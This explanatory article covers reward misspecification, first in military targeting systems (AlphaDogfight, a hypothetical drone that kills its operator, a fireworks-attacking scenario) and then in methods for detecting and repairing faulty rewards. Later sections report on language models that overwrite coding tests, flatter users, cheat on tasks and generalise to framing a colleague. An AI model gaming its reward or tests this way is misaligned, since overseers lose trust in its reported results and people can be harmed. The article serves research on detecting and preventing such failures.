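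A proxy indicator can distort either the evidence or the reward. Suppose a system identifies fighters by a type of card that some migrant workers also use. If the system treats the card as evidence, it will overestimate the probability that these workers are fighters. The developer can discover this error by checking the estimates against people whose status is known. If the developer can't find out who is a fighter and instead rewards the system for every card user it flags, the card becomes part of a proxy reward. Flagging a migrant worker then counts as a success, and more training will make the system better at finding migrant workers.

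A poorly chosen metric can also cause a system to miss civilians. Suppose a system estimates how many civilians are in a building before an attack, and its penalty is the absolute difference between the estimate and the true number. The building is empty 60 percent of the time and holds ten people 40 percent of the time. If the system cannot distinguish the two cases, it minimizes its average penalty by always reporting zero.

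| Estimate | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 10 people | 6.0 |
| 4 people (the true average) | 4.8 |
| Nobody | 4.0 |

The best-scoring estimate is that nobody is there, even if the system has the probabilities exactly right. Squaring the differences would make four the best estimate. This fault could occur in supervised learning as easily as in reinforcement learning. International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so an estimate of zero could make an unlawful attack look acceptable.

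### Where a reward could enter

Much of the identification involves recognizing objects in images. Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* describes software that could flag military trucks that were not in an earlier satellite image, or label an aircraft as a fighter jet, for a person to check. Image classifiers usually learn from labelled examples, so when one makes a mistake, the obvious first step is to check the training data. The article also describes a hypothetical system that learns from American data what friendly forces look like. It might learn that they tend to be tall and then classify short people as enemies.

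Reinforcement learning is better documented in controlling movement, such as flying a simulated fighter jet, than in identifying targets, but it could still affect identification. A developer could use it to refine an object detector, as with the model that drew boxes around absent objects. It could also set the probability at which a system raises an alert, or steer a drone's camera and so determine who is in view.

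Blanchard and Bruun warn that a military system that keeps learning from its users may adopt an individual user's preferences. Suppose a targeting system earns a point whenever an officer approves a recommendation. Busy officers approve 95 of every 100 recommendations to attack a man with a rifle, although 40 of those men are hunters. They approve only 80 of every 100 recommendations to attack a truck, although 90 of those trucks are military. If the system starts by recommending equal numbers of each, a quarter of its recommendations are wrong. Training on approvals leads it to recommend attacking men with rifles more often, and once it recommends nothing else, 40 percent of its recommendations are wrong. SIPRI warns that the speed of such systems could reduce human checks to "rubber stamping", which in this example would also reward the system for its errors.

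Nobody outside the armed forces and their suppliers can say how common such training is. Companies keep many details secret, and the experts at SIPRI's workshop discussed hypothetical cases. There is no well-documented public case of a deployed weapon attacking the wrong target because of a misspecified reward function. Investigators would need the reward function, the system's estimates at the time and reliable information about who or what the target was to confirm such a case.

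### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

Researchers did publish rewards from the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, had AI systems fly simulated F-16 fighters against one another. Heron Systems won, and its system then beat a human pilot in five straight fights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) explains how the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's system, was trained.

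An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping its nose pointed at it, to within about one degree, from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. If d is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d)/2,500

At 1,000 feet this is 0.8, and the direction of the attack makes no difference.

An untrained policy might never line up such a shot, so Pope and colleagues added shaping rewards. They trained three policies for different situations and a fourth to switch between them. One earned reward for pointing at the opponent from directly behind its tail. The other two, called shooters, gained points for lining up a shot and lost points for pointing away from the opponent, flying too low, or letting the opponent line up a shot. Their aiming score did not depend on the angle to the opponent's tail, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

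The size of the rewards also affected what the shooters learned. One shooter's bonus for lining up a shot was about twice as large at 1,000 feet as at 2,900 feet. That shooter learned to take the most damaging shots, even though these could leave it open to a counter-attack. The other shooter, whose bonus did not favour close range, focused on holding a position from which it could keep scoring, even if it scored little.

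A head-on hit did as much damage as a hit from behind at the same distance, so these head-on attacks were not reward hacking by the contest's standards. If an air force wanted its aircraft to avoid such attacks, perhaps because of the risk of collision, the same reward would be misspecified. In either case, the attacks were not identification errors, because the simulator gave each system its opponent's exact position and there were no civilian or friendly aircraft to confuse with the opponent.

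Heron's system also often scored hits when the two aircraft first met, according to Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. Lockheed Martin's rewards cannot explain this, and it is unclear what Heron rewarded. A speaker quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) suggested that the winner might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation. If so, that could have been reward hacking. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons school graduate told viewers that pilots never have such perfect information in real combat.

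### The drone that attacked its operator

A better-known story about a wrong reward in a weapon turned out to be hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that learned in simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The operator sometimes told the drone not to attack, but it "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The conference report, quoted by Willison (2023), presented the story as "one simulated test", and many people believed it.

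Hamilton then said that he had misspoken. In his correction, reproduced by the podcast Law and the Future of War, he said he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had "never run that experiment". He still considered the outcome plausible.

The reward function in the thought experiment does not account for the operator's orders. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. Obeying earns 70 points, while disabling the operator and destroying every site earns 100. In Hamilton's story the drone also cut the communications system, which would still earn 100 points if the developer penalized killing the operator. But training could produce this behaviour only if the simulation allowed attacks on the operator or the communications system, the drone tried one, and the reward function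 still gave points for forbidden targets.

The drone in the story has the wrong goal, but it identifies the missile sites correctly. Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*, introduce a broader argument with a hypothetical from a military AI conference, apparently the same story. They say the challenge is to ensure that an autonomous weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects. This is a case of the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Developers express those goals through objective functions and rewards, but good goals are hard to specify, and a system's intelligence does not prevent it from pursuing a foolish goal.

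Hartridge and Walker-Munro consider the implications for testing and why apparently simple solutions may not work. They connect the problem to states' duties to respect humanitarian and human rights law and to ensure that others respect it. Their argument does not depend on Hamilton's drone having existed, because it concerns what a state should establish before using such a weapon. However, a hypothetical case cannot show how many misidentified targets result from wrong goals and how many from poor recognition.

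### Gunfire and fireworks

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a misspecified reward leads a system to attack the wrong targets. The system is meant to reduce the enemy's presence in an area and is rewarded for how little gunfire its sensors detect. It starts to attack any source of loud noise, including construction sites and celebratory fireworks.

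A system rewarded for reducing recorded gunfire could learn to attack a firework display if its sound detector mistakes fireworks for gunfire. Suppose that in one night scattered gunmen fire 20 shots, a single firework display produces 200 bangs, and the detector counts one bang in ten as a shot. The display then accounts for half of the recorded gunfire. Attacking it would reduce the recorded gunfire more than attacking any one gunman, so training could favour this even if the system's cameras correctly identified the fireworks.

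A perfect sound detector would remove the reward for attacking fireworks, but the reward function would still treat all gunfire as a sign of the enemy. The system could therefore earn reward for reducing gunfire by attacking wedding guests who fire rifles into the air, or even soldiers on its own side.

In a separate scenario about goal misgeneralization, a surveillance drone that should track enemy movements starts following aid convoys. This would look like an ordinary false positive to an observer. As with the CoinRun system, scoring the behaviour with the original reward function would help show whether the reward was at fault. If the reward was not at fault, the drone may have learned the wrong goal, or it may be poor at recognizing vehicles.

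Colijn and Podar argue that regulators should concentrate on the classification algorithm rather than on a weapon's outcomes, because all machine learning relies on some kind of pattern or classification. Their own fireworks scenario suggests this focus would be too narrow. A weapon could classify every sound and person correctly and still attack the wrong people because attacking them earned reward.

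### Testing, legal review and responsibility

SIPRI recommends using data that represent the place where an army will use a system, and suggests testing whether the system treats demographic groups differently. Such tests can reveal a disparity without revealing its cause. Suppose a system's probabilities are accurate, but it recommends attacks above a threshold of 0.5 when the correct threshold is 0.9. In a farming district, 10 people each have a 0.6 probability of being fighters. In a hunting district, where more civilians carry rifles, 100 people each have that probability. Everyone else in both districts is clearly harmless. On average, the system will recommend attacks on 4 harmless people in the farming district and 40 in the hunting district. A tester might conclude that the training data included too few hunters, but adding more would not change the threshold.

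Colijn and Podar object more generally to relying on tests, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as a guarantee, but a tester who can read the reward function knows more about what to look for. If the function rewards quiet, for instance, the tests should include harmless noise.

A weapon's legal review could include reading its reward function. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon, early enough to correct the reward function before deployment. However, many weapons may get no review. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), more than 170 states are parties to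 the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States is not a party and does not accept that Article 36 reflects a rule binding on all states, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

Buchan argues that reviewers must be able to understand how developers trained a system and what its test results mean, although developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does. SIPRI suggests that reviews check whether the datasets are representative. A reviewer who checked only the datasets could approve the weapon that attacks fireworks, because its recordings might be excellent. The reviewer would also need to know what the developer rewarded and how heavily it penalized each kind of error.

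It is less clear how much the cause of an error matters for legal responsibility. According to SIPRI, a misidentification caused by bias may be unlawful largely because someone should have foreseen it, and states can breach their duty to take precautions through negligence alone. Bruun and Bo add that reducing bias may therefore be a legal obligation. A written penalty could be important evidence of what people should have foreseen, because it records a choice about how bad a false alarm is. With a reward model, there may be no such number, and responsibility may be harder to trace through the people who supplied the judgements and the developers who used them.

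*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* addresses the question by looking at how the weapon performs. The law forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military target, and a seriously unreliable or unpredictable weapon seems unlikely to meet this standard. On this view, a weapon that often attacks civilians may be unlawful whether the fault lies in its data or its reward. Some lawyers also argue that the state is responsible either way, because a commander has to authorize the weapon's use. The cause would still determine what the state had to fix.

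A reward function can also express exactly what an army wants and still be unlawful. If commanders care much more about missing a fighter than about killing a civilian, a system trained on those priorities will attack even when the target is unlikely to be a fighter. The reward is not misspecified in the sense used here, because the proxy matches the true reward. A developer who compared the system's behaviour with the commanders' priorities would find no error, so a legal reviewer has to judge the priorities as well.

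## Finding and repairing a wrong reward

Training takes the guard system's written penalties as given, so more recordings of visitors cannot correct them. The developer needs information about what people want, and a few judgements can supply a lot of it. Suppose an experienced guard says the system should let a visitor pass when p is 0.8 and call when p is 0.95. The first answer makes sense only if a false alarm is more than 4 times as bad as a missed intruder, which rules out equal penalties. The second makes sense only if a false alarm is less than 19 times as bad.

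A fault in a reward function may show only after a long series of actions. The usual check is to train a policy and watch what it does. This is slow, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that it can also mislead, because training may fail even with a good reward, and the test may not expose the fault in a bad one. Suppose a person prefers place A, then B, then C, but the reward function ranks them A, C, B. A robot trained on it correctly goes to A, and the fault shows only when the way to A is blocked and the robot goes to C instead of B.

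### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues propose a measure called *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions without training a policy. It also requires a *coverage distribution*, which is a chosen mixture of states, actions and next states on which to compare them. The calculation first removes any potential-based shaping, since this cannot change the best policy. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward when action a leads from state s to state s′, the adjusted reward is

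R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A distance of 0 means that the rewards are equivalent on the cases covered, and 1 means that they are exact opposites.

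Each visit to the gate ends after one action, so apart from a constant, the adjustment subtracts the average reward of the two actions for that visitor.

| Case | Adjusted true reward | Adjusted written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder, call | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intruder, let pass | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless, call | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless, let pass | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If the four cases count equally, ρ is 0.78 and the distance is 0.33. If the coverage distribution instead matches a gate where one visitor in 100 is an intruder, ρ rises to 0.996 and the distance falls to 0.04, although the penalties are just as wrong. This happens because nearly all the cases now involve harmless visitors, for whom the two rewards differ only in scale. A representative sample can therefore make this fault harder to detect.

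A small distance does provide a guarantee. A policy that is optimal for one reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

in return under the other, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward used for scoring. K is large if optimal policies often reach situations that the coverage distribution rarely includes.

In a simulated maze, a reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and a policy trained on it scored −5.6, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies scored −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to make this distance misleadingly low. It matched the true reward except near a false goal, where it was higher than at the real one. Random movement rarely reached the false goal, so the distance was only 0.02 when measured on random movement,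 but it was 0.40 when measured on a mix of random and expert movement. A policy trained on this reward scored −30.

The calculation needs little computing time, and a rough version took 17 seconds in one test. The main obstacle is that developers rarely have the true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with one another instead, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the rewards come from the same judges, who may have made the same mistakes each time.

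### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

A person who cannot write the true reward may still be able to rank examples of behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such a ranking into a score called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC. Their example is a self-driving car:

| Behaviour | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
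|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes on one trip in ten | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Always crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The coefficient is

TAC = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. Four behaviours make six pairs, and only one is reversed here, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

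The developer could raise the crash penalty so that a crash returns −100. The car that crashes on one trip in ten would then return −1, less than a parked car, and the TAC would be 1. But a car that crashed on one trip in 100 would still return 8.9. Few people would prefer that car to a parked one, but the TAC would still be 1 because nobody ranked the car that crashes on one trip in 100.

The ranking should therefore include varied behaviour, and Muslimani and colleagues ranked behaviour from systems partly trained on different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty grid world, scores based on 12 attempts correlated closely with scores based on 1,200. They also asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose the better of two reward functions. The participants chose correctly 65 percent of the time when they saw only the reward functions and 93 percent when they also saw the TAC.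 The study took its "expert" ranking from the task's measure of success, so the ranking contained no human errors and required no expert's time.

Designing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander. Policies trained on the results landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the designer had seen the TAC and 20 percent otherwise. Policies trained on the game's standard reward landed there 100 percent of the time. Designers who saw the TAC still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

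Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximize an approximate TAC directly. For two attempts with predicted returns G₁ and G₂, the model's score is

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first attempt and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sensitive the score is to the difference. The tanh function levels off, so a comparison that the model gets badly wrong has little influence on further training. This helps if the person made a mistake, but it also weakens the correction when the person was right. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, policies trained with this method averaged best laps of 271 seconds, compared with 278 for the usual Bradley–Terry method. In Hopper, a simulated robot task, they scored about 1,011, while policies trained on the true reward scored 2,540.

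### Treating the written reward as evidence

A developer usually has particular situations in mind when writing a reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this to work out what else the developer might have meant. Their method starts from the written reward, the environment it was written for and a set of candidate true rewards. Each candidate is a list of weights w on features of the world, such as the time spent on grass. The probability that w is the true reward is proportional to

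P(w) × exp(βw·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of a candidate reward w before anyone sees the written reward. The features φ describe the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, so w·φ measures how good that behaviour is if w is right. Z(w) prevents a candidate from gaining probability merely by scoring everything highly, and β expresses how reliable the developer is assumed to be.

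Suppose a developer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training environment contains no lava, so lava weights of 10, 0 and −10 all fit the written reward equally well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible weight, −10, so it goes around any lava it meets later. This method reliably avoided lava in their simplest grid worlds.

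A harder version of the test gave the robot no lava sensor, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. The robot still avoided lava when the written reward used those measurements directly. It did worse when the reward used a classifier that could label a square only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and this misidentification gave lava the highest reward on the map.

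Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid a pot of gold as well as lava if neither appeared in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the developer about uncertain cases will be essential. Their method is also slow in complex environments because it has to solve a planning problem for many candidate reward functions. It can't recover a true reward that no weighting of the features can express.

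A more basic limitation is that the method assumes the written reward works well in the training environment. The guard system's equal penalties cause too many false alarms there, and the method would treat those false alarms as evidence that the developer wanted them. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore helps most with situations the developer never considered. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the approach to several training environments. The developer writes a separate reward for each one, and the method infers a single true reward from all of them. The calculation treats these rewards as independent evidence, so if the developer made the same mistake in every one, the inferred reward would be wrong too.

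### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can also leave a faulty reward as it is and limit how far training may exploit it. For language models, they commonly use a KL penalty and maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

according to Wang and colleagues. Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL compares only the two policies' actions.

*Correlated Proxies* argues that comparing actions is not enough when small changes add up. In a diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than a trusted one at each step eventually pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there. It also replaces KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

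maximize J(π, proxy) − λ√χ²(μ, μ₀), with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the new and trusted policies. Under the trusted policy, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. A proxy that correlates more closely with the true reward needs a smaller penalty.

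The χ² divergence penalises behaviour that the trusted policy almost never shows much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Suppose a new policy spends half its time in a state where the trusted policy spends one step in 1,000. The KL divergence is then 2.8 and √χ² is 15.8. If the trusted policy spends only one step in a million there, KL rises to 6.2 and √χ² to 500.

The penalty comes from a theorem. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

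true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.375.

The table shows true rewards from four of the paper's tests, each on its own scale. In the diabetes test, the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy puts too much weight on cost, which reverses the roles in the experiment by Pan and colleagues.

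| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy without penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic simulation neither came near the result of training on the true reward, because staying close to a mediocre policy limits how much the new one can improve. The language model gives a single answer to each prompt, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, and only the change from KL to χ² made a difference.

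To use this method, a developer needs an acceptable policy to start from and an estimate of r, which depends on the unknown true reward. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose a strength this way. The method also requires a second neural network to estimate the occupancy divergence during training.

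### Correcting the reward with comparisons

Once training has exposed a fault, people can compare the bad behaviour with something better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and learn only a correction g:

corrected reward = written reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, collect comparisons between its attempts and a reference policy's, and update g. The reference policy may be a simple rule or an older system.

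A comparison does not determine which attempt has the wrong score. Suppose the traffic reward gives 12 points to an attempt that blocks the on-ramp and 10 to one with ordinary merging, and a person prefers the second. Adding 3 points to the merging attempt would fix the order, and so would deducting 3 from the blocking attempt. Adding points could also reward the reference policy's mistakes, so the method favours deducting them. It does this by minimizing

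L + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. L⁺ penalizes any correction to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, and L⁻ penalizes corrections to the preferred attempt in the other pairs. The weights on L⁺ and L⁻ shrink over the rounds, so the method can still raise a score that is too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. In all four, it matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and produced better policies than the reference policy. Its advantage in traffic was not statistically significant. The method still matched or outperformed the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialized.

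Collecting judgements on current behaviour also helped Christiano and colleagues in Pong, but these experiments suggest that the choice of comparison matters too. One alternative learned a correction from pairs of attempts by the current policy, without a reference policy. Even after many comparisons, it did not find enough good behaviour to learn from. New judgements are also useless if the judges cannot see the fault, as when the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

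A formula with some random error produced the comparisons in these tests because collecting them from experts would have cost too much. Each round of repair also requires more policy training. In the diabetes task, the policy eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward continued for longer than it had during the repair process, so the repaired reward still had a fault.

### Repairs for language models

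Many language models now train on rewards from automatic checks, such as whether an answer matches a known solution or follows a required format. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and earned reward only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer itself, accuracy improved more than four times as much per unit of reward gained. A developer with even a small set of reliable answers can notice such a gap early by plotting accuracy beside reward.

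*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in small grid worlds with faulty rewards and found that reinforcement learning did not correct the failures.

One repair is to add a reward model or a second language model that judges whether an answer does what the user meant. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that storing and running the extra model throughout training takes memory and computing time. The extra model is also a proxy with its own faults.

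Another repair starts with the trained model. *IR³* (2026) infers the reward that a language model appears to have learned and separates it into a sound part and a part that encourages hacking. It then proposes retraining on the sound part alone, subtracting the hacking part, keeping the hacking part below a fixed limit, or selecting answers that score well without it. All four depend on separating the two parts correctly. If the method classed a useful feature as hacking, retraining would discourage good answers.

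Developers can also look for reward hacking during training and penalize it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties with changed instructions on Qwen3-4B, a small model that could overwrite its coding tests or earn reward for flattering users. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without these loopholes. Penalties can only discourage hacks that developers detect, and the detectors that Pan and colleagues tested were unreliable.

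### Changing the training instructions

A different approach leaves the faulty reward in place and changes what the model learns from it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of unwanted behaviour but rewrote the prompts to ask for that behaviour. For instance, if the examples contained code that passed only the supplied tests, the prompts asked for such code. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when asked and is less likely to cheat under ordinary instructions. In four settings, this reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of useful skill. Prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training were also more effective when used in training.

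The effect can be large. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic puzzles, using prompts that included a sentence pointing out a loophole. The models exploited the loophole nearly every time during training, but almost never after the sentence was removed.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether changing the training prompt also stops reward hacking from spreading into other misconduct. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so on nearly every attempt. They also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations, including one in which a model could frame a colleague to expand its own role. When the training prompt said "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this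 case", the models still cheated but scored about as well on these evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny then tried to achieve the same effect in advance, so that it would survive later training by someone else. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after the same coding training, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given neither the documents nor the changed instructions. The documents also made it learn to cheat sooner.

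Changing the instructions has not always helped. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method, labeling training examples by how they are evaluated, but tests it only in two deliberately small experiments. Developers also cannot rely on forbidding hacking when the model is in use, since models playing puzzle games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) still hacked some of the time under an explicit ban.

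The unwanted behaviour may also remain in the model after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a different paper from the one by Wichers and colleagues with the same main title, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well under ordinary instructions, but the instruction "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back, and even "You write secure code" brought back some of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found the same weakness in GPT-4.1 under several harmless instructions. A developer who tested these models only with their default instructions would have concluded that the training had worked.
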